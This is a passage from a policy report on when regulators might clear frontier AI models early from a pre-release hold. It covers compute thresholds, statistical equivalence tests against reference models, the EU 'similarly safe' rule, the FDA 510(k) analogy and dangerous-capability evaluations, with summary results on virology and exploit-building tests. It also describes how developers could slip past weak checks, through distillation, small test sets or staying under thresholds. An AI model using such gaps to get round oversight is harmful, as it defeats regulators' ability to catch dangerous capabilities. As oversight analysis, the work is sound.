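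Anthropic (2026) proposed another combination in its Advanced AI Framework in June. The framework would cover developers that train models using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria at least annually. Anthropic concedes that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

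| Law or proposal | Compute line | Revenue or spending test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | For large developers' extra duties | Enacted |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | For large developers' extra duties | Enacted |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26 FLOP | Over $50 million revenue for all frontier developers | Discussion draft |
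| Anthropic's framework | 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion R&D | Company proposal |

The main reason for a revenue or spending test is to spare small companies. It also compensates for the falling price of compute, which brings more developers over any fixed compute threshold. Legislators amended California's earlier bill, SB 1047, for this reason, adding a requirement that the model's training compute cost at least $100 million (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

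These are sensible reasons for deciding who must file paperwork, but they don't show whether a model is dangerous. A company with $40 million in revenue could release a model that is as good at hacking as a rich competitor's, so an agency shouldn't treat low revenue as a reason to clear a model early.

### How many models are above each line

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it thought were below that threshold but couldn't rule out. Figures for later dates are mainly projections. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) starts from 23 such models at the end of 2024 and projects a median of 165 by the end of 2028. Its yearly growth rates imply about 77 by the end of 2026.

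The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch's data was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, plausibly as few as 10 or as many as 80. The projection covers only notable models and counts a base model and its later variants as one, so an agency that examined each variant separately would have more models to examine than the projection counts.

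The EU has been under pressure to raise its training-compute threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, even though tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold within months.

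### When low compute could matter to a hold

Whether training compute can help clear a model depends on why the model is being held. Suppose a law holds every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Clearing the lower-compute models would then require a second threshold, perhaps 10^26 FLOP. If officials always cleared the models between the two thresholds, the legislature might as well have set the first one at 10^26.

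The argument for clearing low-compute models is that they are probably weak. That argument doesn't apply under Executive Order 14409, which covers models because they have shown advanced hacking ability on the NSA's benchmark. Low compute might even be a reason for concern, since other developers could afford to build a similar model.

Compute is more useful when a hold covers many models that nobody has tested. A law might, for example, require a few large companies to submit every model they release, including small ones for translation or customer service. Officials would then want an easy way to identify the ones that need little attention.

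Even then, the line has to separate dangerous models from harmless ones very well. In the previous section's example, 50 of 1,000 submitted models are dangerous and the tolerable probability of a serious problem is 0.5%. Suppose half of the 950 harmless models fall below the compute line. If two dangerous models also fall below it, they make up 0.42% of the cleared group, which is within the limit. Three would make up 0.63%, which exceeds it. At least 48 of the 50 dangerous models therefore have to be above the line.

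### How well compute predicts ability

Compute predicts general ability fairly well among similar models. Epoch estimated the training compute of language models from their benchmark scores and compared the estimates with the known figures. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. That is a strong relationship, given that training runs differ in compute by factors of thousands.

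But a factor of two can determine which side of an agency's threshold a model falls on. One of the test models, Qwen-2.5 72B, used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which would put it a little below the EU's threshold, but its scores were typical of a model that used 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. DeepSeek-v2 performed like a model with more than four times its actual compute. Epoch also limited the comparison to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama-3 family, and it didn't use the method for reasoning models, which may follow a different pattern. The relationship between scores and compute is presumably weaker across all the models an agency might see.

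More training compute doesn't reliably mean a more capable model at the top of the range either. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

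All of this evidence concerns general benchmarks, but early clearance depends on dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan say the machine-learning literature contains no finding that models above 10^26 FLOP are particularly likely to have catastrophic potential. Supporters of SB 1047 mostly defended that threshold as a rough way to capture the next generation of models.

Specialised models are even harder to clear by training compute. *The California Report* notes that models for different kinds of data use vastly different amounts of compute, and Epoch found no publicly disclosed biology model above 10^25 FLOP. An agency that cleared everything below that line would have cleared every known biology model, including any that could help to design a pathogen.

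### The same ability for less compute

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, through better data, architectures and training methods. This algorithmic progress makes any fixed clearance line less safe over time. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months of o1's release. Epoch thinks that o1 was above the EU's line of 10^25 FLOP and that o3-mini was probably below it. If both estimates are right, it took less than a year for a model below the line to match one above it in those subjects.

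If the compute needed for some ability halves every h months, the time it takes to fall by a factor of R is

t = h × log₂(R)

Suppose a dangerous ability needs 10^26 FLOP of training compute today and officials clear every model trained with less than 10^25. To close this tenfold gap, the compute the ability needs must halve about 3.3 times. If each halving takes eight months, a plausible pace for language models, the threshold is safe for about 27 months. If each takes a year, it is safe for about 40 months.

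So a clearance line should fall over time. Coverage lines face pressure to rise, because as training compute grows, a fixed line captures more models that are no longer exceptional. Epoch estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. France and Germany's request made sense for coverage. But if a government used a single number for both coverage and clearance, raising it to reduce paperwork would also clear more capable models without examination. Tying the number to the frontier would be worse. At that rate of growth, a line set at a tenth of the largest training run would rise 25-fold in two years, while the compute needed for a dangerous ability was falling.

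One possible correction is to use "effective compute", which *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes as a measure that accounts for gains in algorithmic efficiency. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP using methods four times as efficient as a reference method would count as 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Effective compute measures ability better than raw compute, but the agency would have to test models trained with a new method to learn how efficient the method is. It would then lose the main advantage of using raw compute, which is available before any tests.

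### What the training figure leaves out

A model's ability can increase after training ends. Reasoning models such as o1 work through a problem before answering, and they generally do better when given more time. This extra computation happens at run time, so it isn't counted as training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing threshold regimes and found that all of them use training compute and none imposes duties based on run-time compute.

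An agency that clears a model on its training figure is therefore assuming something about how much users will spend running it. That assumption can quickly become outdated. Epoch reports that the price of running language models at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. An attack that cost $9,000 to run when officials cleared the model might cost between $10 and $1,000 a year later. Users can also run many copies together. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

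Training compute can understate the capability of a model made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Suppose a developer spends 10^26 FLOP on a large model, then uses its answers to train a 20-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10^23 FLOP for the smaller model, or 0.6% of the larger one's figure, though much of its ability may come from the larger model. A clearance rule therefore has to state whether the larger model's compute counts. Including all of it would make even the smallest distilled model look like a frontier model, but excluding it would often greatly understate the risk.

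Post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training on text, has a similar effect. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that it once took about 1% of the compute budget, but that by mid-2025 industry observers put it at 10% to 20%. A model that used 3 × 10^24 FLOP in initial training and 15% more in post-training would finish at about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a small increase even if post-training taught it to carry out long tasks by itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also warns against relying on the compute used in initial training, because reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and run-time compute have become relatively more important.

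Modifications to a cleared model need their own rule. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold exempts thousands of minor adaptations. But if it were used for early clearance, it would let a developer add a large amount of reinforcement learning to a cleared model without seeking clearance again.

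Developers could also use any of these methods to stay under a compute threshold, but the compute figure would mislead officials even if every developer reported it honestly.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds argue that officials can use training compute to decide what to examine because it is cheap to measure, objective and available early. Few claim that it measures danger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a compute threshold keeps the burden low because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. *The California Report* recommends against using compute alone but says it may work best as an initial filter to find developers that deserve more scrutiny. *Beyond Training* also describes compute as a useful pre-screen.

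This is a good defence of using compute to select models for testing. If the filter catches a harmless model, later tests can correct the mistake. But a dangerous model that the filter lets through goes untested, so the mistake stays hidden until something goes wrong. As *The Closing Window* (2026) points out, a training threshold is effective only if models trainable below it remain non-dangerous. Early clearance on compute alone assumes this, and the defenders' recommendation to test the models the filter catches does not support it.

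Ball and Ramakrishnan would replace the filter with regulation of the companies that develop frontier AI, which would apply once a company spends something like $1 billion a year on research and development. They argue that companies change more slowly than models, and that some serious risks, such as stolen algorithms or sabotage by an employee, don't come from any particular model. A spending trigger also avoids difficult questions about what counts as training compute, such as whether to include failed runs or the computation used to generate synthetic data. Unlike a trigger based on dangerous abilities, it gives companies no reason to avoid looking for those abilities.

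*The California Report* is more sceptical, concluding that generic developer-level thresholds seem "generally undesirable" at present. Such thresholds would miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. Anthropic's proposal would also miss it, because it covers only large companies with large training runs.

Regulating companies instead of models does not give officials a way to decide which models to clear early. A covered company's frontier model and its customer-service model are both held, and the company's spending cannot distinguish them because it is the same for both. A compute figure would be most useful for making this distinction, but it would wrongly clear models like o1-mini and o3-mini, the small models that Ball and Ramakrishnan use to criticise compute thresholds.

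### Where a clearance line might go

There is no agreed level of compute below which models are safe. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify thresholds. Their thresholds for prohibiting training differ by a factor of 1,000, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The lowest threshold for licensing or monitoring is 10^22 FLOP, which would cover even the 3.8-billion-parameter model in the Commission's example.

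An agency could instead find the least compute used to train any model that evaluators have found dangerous, and set its line some margin below that. Suppose that model used 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the agency revises its line once a year. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, the agency would divide by 2.8 to cover a year of progress, and by another 1.3 to cover the 30% error in developers' estimates. Run-time reasoning and post-training might justify a further factor of ten, though that number is a guess. The resulting line is about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a seventh of the EU's threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* calls a line of 10^24 the most cautious option, but warns that regulating every model above it may create unnecessary burdens. That objection is weaker here, because a model above a clearance line only has to be tested.

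Training compute below such a line could justify a short confirmatory test in place of full review. It might justify clearance with no test for an ordinary language model that the developer hosts itself and didn't distil from a stronger one. It can't justify skipping the test for a specialised biology model, or for an open-weight model, whose users can add training and run-time compute that the agency never sees. It also can't outweigh a test that has already found a dangerous ability. Few frontier models would qualify, so most of the time saved would come from the small models that large developers release alongside their main ones.

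## Clearing models that do not advance the frontier

Training compute is an indirect measure of capability. An agency can also compare capabilities directly by testing a new model against a reference model that its developer has already released and evaluators have already assessed. If the new model is no more capable than the reference model, a long evaluation should find little that the earlier assessment missed.

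In the clearance rule p × H < C, a good comparison lowers p, the probability of a serious problem that triage missed, because the reference model has already been through full review and perhaps months of public use. The comparison may also lower H, since attackers gain little from a model that matches one they already have.

Matching an existing model's ability supports early clearance only if the existing model's own risk was acceptable, the new model's safeguards are at least as strong, and the developer plans to release it to much the same people. Officials reportedly stepped in on GPT-5.6 because it was "Mythos-like", so they treated matching an existing model as a reason for concern. A rule based only on whether GPT-5.6 was better than Mythos might have cleared it. But Anthropic had first limited Mythos to a few organisations, so its existence did not show that an equally capable model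 was safe to release to the public.

### The European rule for "similarly safe" models

The closest existing rule is in the EU's code of practice, a voluntary set of commitments for meeting the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. Appendix 2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model and skip some of the usual work. The status applies to one risk at a time, so a model can qualify for biological weapons and still need all the usual work for hacking.

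A reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It went on the market before the Commission published the code in July 2025, or it has completed the code's full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models.
- The developer can see enough of its architecture, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for the developer's own models, and for others only if the developer has everything it would need to assess them in full, including the weights. A rival's closed model will therefore rarely qualify.
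- There is no other reasonable ground to think its risks unacceptable.

The developer then compares the new model with the reference. It must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. It must also run lightweight benchmarks of general ability and the specific dangerous ability, and the new model's scores must all be no higher than the reference's, within a negligible margin of error. The code allows "minor increases" in capability that don't materially increase the risk. Finally, the developer must not know of any difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to raise the risk materially. In all these checks, it must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and gaps in its knowledge of the reference.

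If the model passes, the developer no longer needs independent external evaluators for that risk, and it doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to the model after release. It can also skip publishing a summary of its report on the model. If the model passes for every identified risk, the developer can skip the six-monthly report updates otherwise required for its most capable models. It must still assess the model itself and justify the comparison to the AI Office.

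Most of this relief is from outside scrutiny, which a hold is meant to provide. The developer alone decides whether the relief applies. Its report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. The interim version doesn't have to justify the comparison, so the AI Office may not see the justification until three weeks after release. An agency using this rule for early clearance would have to make the decision itself, before release, and check at least some of the scores.

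If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the code gives the developer six months to find another or do the work it skipped. That is a long time to leave a doubtful model on the market, and the remedy has little value once people have downloaded the weights.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, calls the clause "pretty broad" and gives the example of a developer that trains three Anthropic-style models together: the large Opus, the medium Sonnet and the small Haiku. If the developer can demonstrate that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has very little left to do for them.

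Clearing the smaller models in a family is probably the best use of the criterion, but it saves less time than it seems to. In the GPT-5.6 family, evaluators could have used Sol as the reference for the smaller Luna only after they had finished evaluating Sol, and by then both models were ready for release. To clear Luna before Sol, the agency would have had to compare it with an older model, such as GPT-5.5.

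### How developers decide when to test again

Developers face a similar question each time they update a model, and they answer it mostly in qualitative terms. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that nine of the twelve developer policies it surveys address how often to evaluate models.

Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* called for a new risk assessment of a later version of a model if it had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google replaced version 3.0 of the framework with version 3.1 in April 2026.

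OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every frontier model the company plans to release externally, but it covers incremental updates and distilled models only if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from one that fell short of its High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures. Any equivalence rule would benefit from the framework's provision that a significant change in how people can use an unchanged model, such as letting them fine-tune it or download its weights, can require a new assessment.

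*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after a model called Astra came near its critical threshold for cyber ability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet Californian and European law, uses the EU exemption for similarly safe models to skip report updates. It also lists the release of an updated model as a possible trigger for lighter tests.

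Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the best-constructed comparison of new models with earlier ones. Anthropic promises a new risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already publicly analysed. A series of small upgrades will trigger a new analysis once they add up to a significant one, because Anthropic compares each model with the last one it analysed, which may be several releases back. However, the policy doesn't specify how much more capable a model must be, and Anthropic decides this itself.

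None of these rules sets a numerical threshold. A company can use words like "material" or "significant" because the same people apply them each time and bear the consequences of any extra caution. An agency applying them to several competitors would have to explain why it judged one developer's improvement material and another's not.

### An undefined state of the art

The American framework has a more serious version of the same problem because, according to Axios, it doesn't define "state-of-the-art". Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* reports that the definition of a covered model was still unsettled in September. One source summed up the government's approach as telling companies "you know what I mean". Officials had presented the final text at a meeting where nobody could scan or photograph it, so the companies were working largely from memory.

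The EU code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. This definition doesn't help determine whether a model is at the frontier, because the code uses the term for the methods developers should use to assess and reduce risk.

The missing details could change the result for a particular model. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 was much worse at exploiting software flaws than the version of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic had given to selected partners. GPT-5.5 therefore fell short of the state of the art if that includes models only selected partners can use, but it may have been the state of the art if only models available to everyone count. The result could also depend on whether officials compare general ability or hacking, and on whether they compare models on the day of submission or the day of release, since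 a competitor could overtake a record-breaking model between the two dates.

Under a workable definition, the agency would publish a dated list of reference models. It would treat a new model as advancing the state of the art in a given skill if the model might exceed the best listed model in that skill by more than a stated margin. The agency could keep some of the tests secret, but developers would know which models theirs would be compared with.

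A model can be behind the state of the art, however precisely that is defined, and still be unsafe. If the best available model is very dangerous, the second-best may be too.

### Testing whether two models are equivalent

Suppose an agency gives both models the same 400 hacking tasks. The reference model solves 120 (30%) and the new model solves 128 (32%). The new model looks two percentage points better, but another 400 tasks might have given a different gap, so the agency needs to know how large the true gap could plausibly be.

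It should first choose a margin, the largest advance it is willing to ignore, and then calculate an upper confidence bound on the gap:

upper bound = (new rate − reference rate) + 1.645 × standard error

With n tasks for each model, the standard error is

√[new rate × (1 − new rate)/n + reference rate × (1 − reference rate)/n]

The multiplier 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% bound, so a model whose true advance equals the margin will pass about 5% of the time, and a model with a larger advance will pass less often. Researchers use the same reasoning in drug trials to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one.

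In the example, the standard error is about 3.3 points and the upper bound is about 7.4. With a margin of 5 points, the new model fails. If both models attempt 4,000 tasks and succeed at the same rates, the bound falls to about 3.7 and the new model passes.

| Tasks | Reference solves | New model solves | Gap | Upper bound | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 120 | 120 | 0 | 5.3 | No |
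| 400 | 120 | 128 | 2 | 7.4 | No |
| 4,000 | 1,200 | 1,280 | 2 | 3.7 | Yes |

In the first row, a model that scores exactly the same as the reference on 400 tasks still fails. The agency would need about 1,040 tasks to give a model that is truly equal to the reference an 80% chance of passing.

Clearing a new model whenever it is not *significantly* better than the reference would reward weak tests, so a developer seeking clearance would prefer the smallest test available. Suppose the agency uses only 40 tasks, of which the reference solves 12 and the new model 18. An ordinary significance test would find no significant difference, even though the new model scored 15 percentage points higher and the upper bound on its advance is about 33 points.

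There is a cheaper way to get a tighter bound. The calculation above treats the two sets of results as independent, but if both models attempt the same tasks, evaluators can compare them task by task. Suppose that, out of 400 tasks, the new model solves 24 that the reference fails and the reference solves 16 that the new model fails. The gap is still two points. The standard error now depends only on the 40 tasks where the models differ:

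√[24 + 16 − (24 − 16)²/400] / 400 ≈ 1.6 points

The upper bound is about 4.6, and the new model passes with only 400 tasks. If the models differ on 100 tasks, 54 to 46, the bound is about 6.1 and the new model fails. Pairing therefore helps most when the models are closely related, as with an update to an existing model. Such models are also the most likely candidates for this kind of clearance. Pairing requires the agency to keep the reference model's result on every task, not just its total score.

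Repeating a task averages out a model's luck on that task but doesn't show how the model would do on tasks outside the test set, so running 400 tasks ten times each is not a substitute for running 4,000 tasks. The new model and the reference model also need the same tools and running time. An old reference score, obtained with worse tools, would make the new model look like a bigger advance than it is.

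The margin is harder to justify than the arithmetic. One approach would be to find the weakest model that evaluators have judged dangerous and measure how far above the reference it scores. If the reference scores 30% and the dangerous model scores 50%, a 5-point margin covers a quarter of that gap, but it covers five-sixths if the dangerous model scores 36%.

### What equal scores can hide

A model's average score can barely change even when it improves sharply at one dangerous skill. Suppose a test has 400 tasks, 40 for each of ten skills. A new model solves 20 of the tasks on writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), up from 4, and one fewer task in each of eight other skills. Its total rises only from 120 to 128, but its success rate at writing exploits rises from 10% to 50%.

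The agency should therefore test each dangerous skill separately and require the model to pass every test. This doesn't make false clearance more likely, because a model with a real jump in one skill must still pass that skill's test. But it produces more unnecessary holds. If an equally capable model has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has about an 11% chance of passing them all. Raising that 11% to 95% would take about 3,000 tasks per skill at the success rates in the example, or fewer with pairing.

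Few hacking tests are that large. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes about fifteen. Cybench has 40 tasks, ExploitBench 41 vulnerabilities, ExploitGym 898, and CyberGym 1,507. If two models each solved 12 of Cybench's 40 tasks, the upper bound on the gap between their true success rates would be about 17 percentage points, before adjusting for both models having attempted the same tasks.

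The agency should also compare the old and new models at equal cost. Suppose each has a 5% chance of completing an attack per attempt, but an attempt costs $100 with the old model and $10 with the new one. The two would score the same on a test that allowed one attempt each. But a criminal with $1,000 could make ten attempts with the old model, for a 40% chance of at least one success, or a hundred with the new one, for a chance above 99%.

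Access to tools can also make a model much more dangerous, even if its weights stay the same. For example, a model may only be able to answer questions when it is evaluated, while a later version can run code on a network. The EU code partly addresses this by defining the comparison as between individual versions of a model, since versions can differ in their tools and safeguards.

### How large an advance was Claude Mythos Preview?

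The argument over Claude Mythos Preview shows how hard it can be to measure an advance, even when many people are trying. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and described it as a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on several cybersecurity benchmarks.

Epoch AI combined the public benchmark results into a single index and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The index used far more evidence than is available for most models, but the upper estimate of the model's lead was still about four times the lower one.

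Epoch gives two reasons for the earlier confusion, and both could affect an equivalence test. First, some evaluators had tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the much stronger version that went to partners in April. Second, several of the benchmarks were nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already scored close to the maximum. Two models with such scores may be equal or very far apart in ability. Newer and harder tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, revealed the gap.

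The agency should never count a saturated benchmark as evidence of equivalence. It should also test the version the developer will release, because the clearance may otherwise apply to a different model.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AISI, reports continued improvement on short hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. On one of those simulations, Cooling Tower, the April version of Mythos succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model AISI tested had failed all 10. The difference isn't statistically significant by the usual 5% standard, because a split at least that lopsided would occur about one time in ten even if Mythos were no better than one of those other models. A rule that cleared models unless they were significantly better would therefore have missed what looks like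 a new ability.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Epoch found no unsaturated benchmark for this skill, so it looked at how many flaws were reported in real software. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. Some of that increase probably came from spending, because Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. In the heavily audited curl library, which other AI tools had already checked, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

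Epoch concluded that Mythos was a clear advance in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advance in finding them was unclear. IAPS, in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, interprets the evidence as showing significant advances in both. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos didn't break the trend given its size and the time since earlier models, though it still reached a worrying level of capability.

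The dispute about the trend doesn't matter for early clearance, because a model exactly on trend is still better than last year's. The agency needs to know how far the new model exceeds a particular reference, and Mythos would have failed that comparison on exploits alone. But Epoch published its review 65 days after the announcement, more than twice the length of the American hold. An agency with only days to decide should leave the hold in place when the evidence on one skill is missing.

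### Small steps and the example of medical devices

A series of small permitted advances can add up to a large one. Suppose each new model is two points better than the last, and the agency compares it with its predecessor using 4,000 tasks and a 5-point margin. Each model has nearly a 90% chance of passing. After five releases, the latest model is ten points better than anything the agency has fully reviewed, and the chance that all five passed is about even. If the agency instead compares every release with the original reference model, the third release is six points better and has less than a 1% chance of passing.

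The EU code does not expressly rule out clearing a model by comparison with one that was itself cleared by comparison. It does require a newer reference model to have completed the full assessment, which suggests that a "similarly safe" model would not qualify, since it may have skipped parts of that assessment. But a developer could argue that a model which lawfully used the exemptions has completed everything the code required of it. A clearance rule should settle the matter by accepting only models that have passed full review as references.

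Under American medical-device law, manufacturers of most moderate-risk devices use a route known as 510(k), after a section of the statute. They must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at least 90 days before marketing a device and show that it is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and either the same technology or a different technology that raises no different questions of safety and leaves the device just as safe and effective. The predicate can itself have been cleared by comparison with an earlier device, and the chain can go back to a device sold before May 1976, when the modern law took effect. The riskiest devices generally need premarket approval instead, which requires direct evidence that the device is safe and effective.

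In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court observed that the 510(k) process focuses on equivalence, not safety, so a new device can qualify by being equivalent to a predicate device that nobody properly tested.

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one such chain. The FDA had cleared DePuy's ASR XL hip implant without a clinical trial, and the company withdrew it in 2010 because too many patients needed it replaced. The chain behind the clearance included 95 earlier devices and spanned more than five decades. Each comparison may have seemed reasonable to the officials who made it.

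Recall figures are broader but more ambiguous. *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 in which the FDA considered death or serious harm possible. Of these devices, 80 (71%) had come through 510(k) and 21 (19%) through premarket approval. The same year, an Institute of Medicine committee recommended replacing the 510(k) route because it was not a reliable check on safety, but the FDA kept it.

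Defenders of the system have a good answer to the 71% figure: the great majority of devices that the FDA reviews come through 510(k). The law professor Ralph Hall studied recalls over the same period and found that fewer than 0.5% of 510(k) submissions had led to a recall in the most serious class. Most of the serious recalls came from problems that arose after the devices went on sale, such as manufacturing faults, which a longer review would probably not have caught. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin et al., 2021) found that manufacturers had recalled about 11% of devices cleared through 510(k) between 2008 and 2017, compared with about 27% of those with premarket approval. The raw share of recalls is therefore poor evidence against clearance by comparison, although these rates don't show that the lighter review is safer, because the FDA sends the riskiest devices to the stricter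 one.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) is more useful because it compares 510(k) devices with each other. It identified the predicates of 127 devices that had recalls in the most serious class. Of these devices, 56 (44%) relied on a predicate that had itself had such a recall. Relying on one was associated with more than six times the risk of a serious recall. Similar devices tend to share flaws, so the recalled predicate need not have caused the later device's failure. But its recall was a warning, and the system let manufacturers keep using it as a predicate.

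The comparison with AI is imperfect. The FDA clears thousands of devices a year, so researchers can measure how often its method fails, but a government may see only a few dozen frontier models. A misused model can also harm people who never used it, whereas a device can harm only the patients who receive it. A failure rate that is tolerable for devices could therefore be far too high for models.

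The device system also shows that old references can cause problems. In 2018, the FDA reported that nearly a fifth of 510(k) clearances relied on predicates more than ten years old, and it encouraged manufacturers to use newer ones with modern safety features. An AI agency can avoid choosing between drift and obsolescence by using two references. It would compare a new model's abilities with those of a fixed, fully reviewed model, and its safeguards with the best that developers currently use. If either reference later proved unsafe, the agency would stop using it for new clearances that day.

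## Clearing on dangerous-capability test results

An agency can also test a new model for dangerous capabilities and clear it if its scores fall below a capability threshold, without comparing it with an older model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry report, lists the usual subjects of these tests: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber threats, and some kinds of autonomous behaviour.

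Dangerous-capability testing is the most direct of the four grounds for clearance, because it measures the abilities officials are worried about. But the leading models have already crossed many of the thresholds, so this ground would mostly clear models that are noticeably less capable.

### Biology and chemistry

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report the company published with the model in September, describes the company's tests in detail. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do the whole job without a person.

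OpenAI thinks hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice, so its tests for the High level cover experiments that have gone wrong. The virology test has 322 questions, each describing a laboratory situation followed by four to ten statements. The model gets credit for a question only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its threshold at 31%, about what an expert at the 80th percentile scored.

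| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit lab knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper estimate. On that basis, Astra crossed three of the four thresholds, and the company treats it as High.

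Some of these thresholds are based on very few people's scores. OpenAI tested 19 scientists on the published protocols and 12 on the unpublished ones. The 80th percentile of 12 people is roughly the third-best score, so replacing one scientist could move the threshold noticeably.

To test for the Critical level, OpenAI asks the model to predict experimental results it hasn't seen. In one test, the model gets 5,000 variants of a virus shell with measurements of how well each one assembles, then ranks 1,100 more. Astra's ranking had a correlation of 0.528 with the real results, below the threshold of 0.600 but above the 0.288 scored by a simple method using a free protein model. Astra also fell short on three new tests, whose thresholds came partly from a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI calls setting those thresholds "difficult" and expects to change them.

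### Cyber attack

In a typical hacking test, the model receives flawed software and must build a working attack on it. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym has 869 such challenges. To pass one, the model must break into the target and retrieve a hidden string, and an AI judge must then confirm that it used the intended flaw. ExploitBench, by contrast, gives partial credit for up to 16 steps on each of its 41 flaws, so a model that often gets halfway would look much better on ExploitBench than on ExploitGym.

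OpenAI's Critical threshold has no benchmark score. A model crosses it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only the goal. Deciding whether a model can do either takes expert judgement.

OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and let it run up to 64 helper agents, but offered no technical hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a build that lacked some of the public version's protections, and after another 12 hours it had broken the public version. It also broke a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI gives no human baseline for these results.

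### Autonomous AI research

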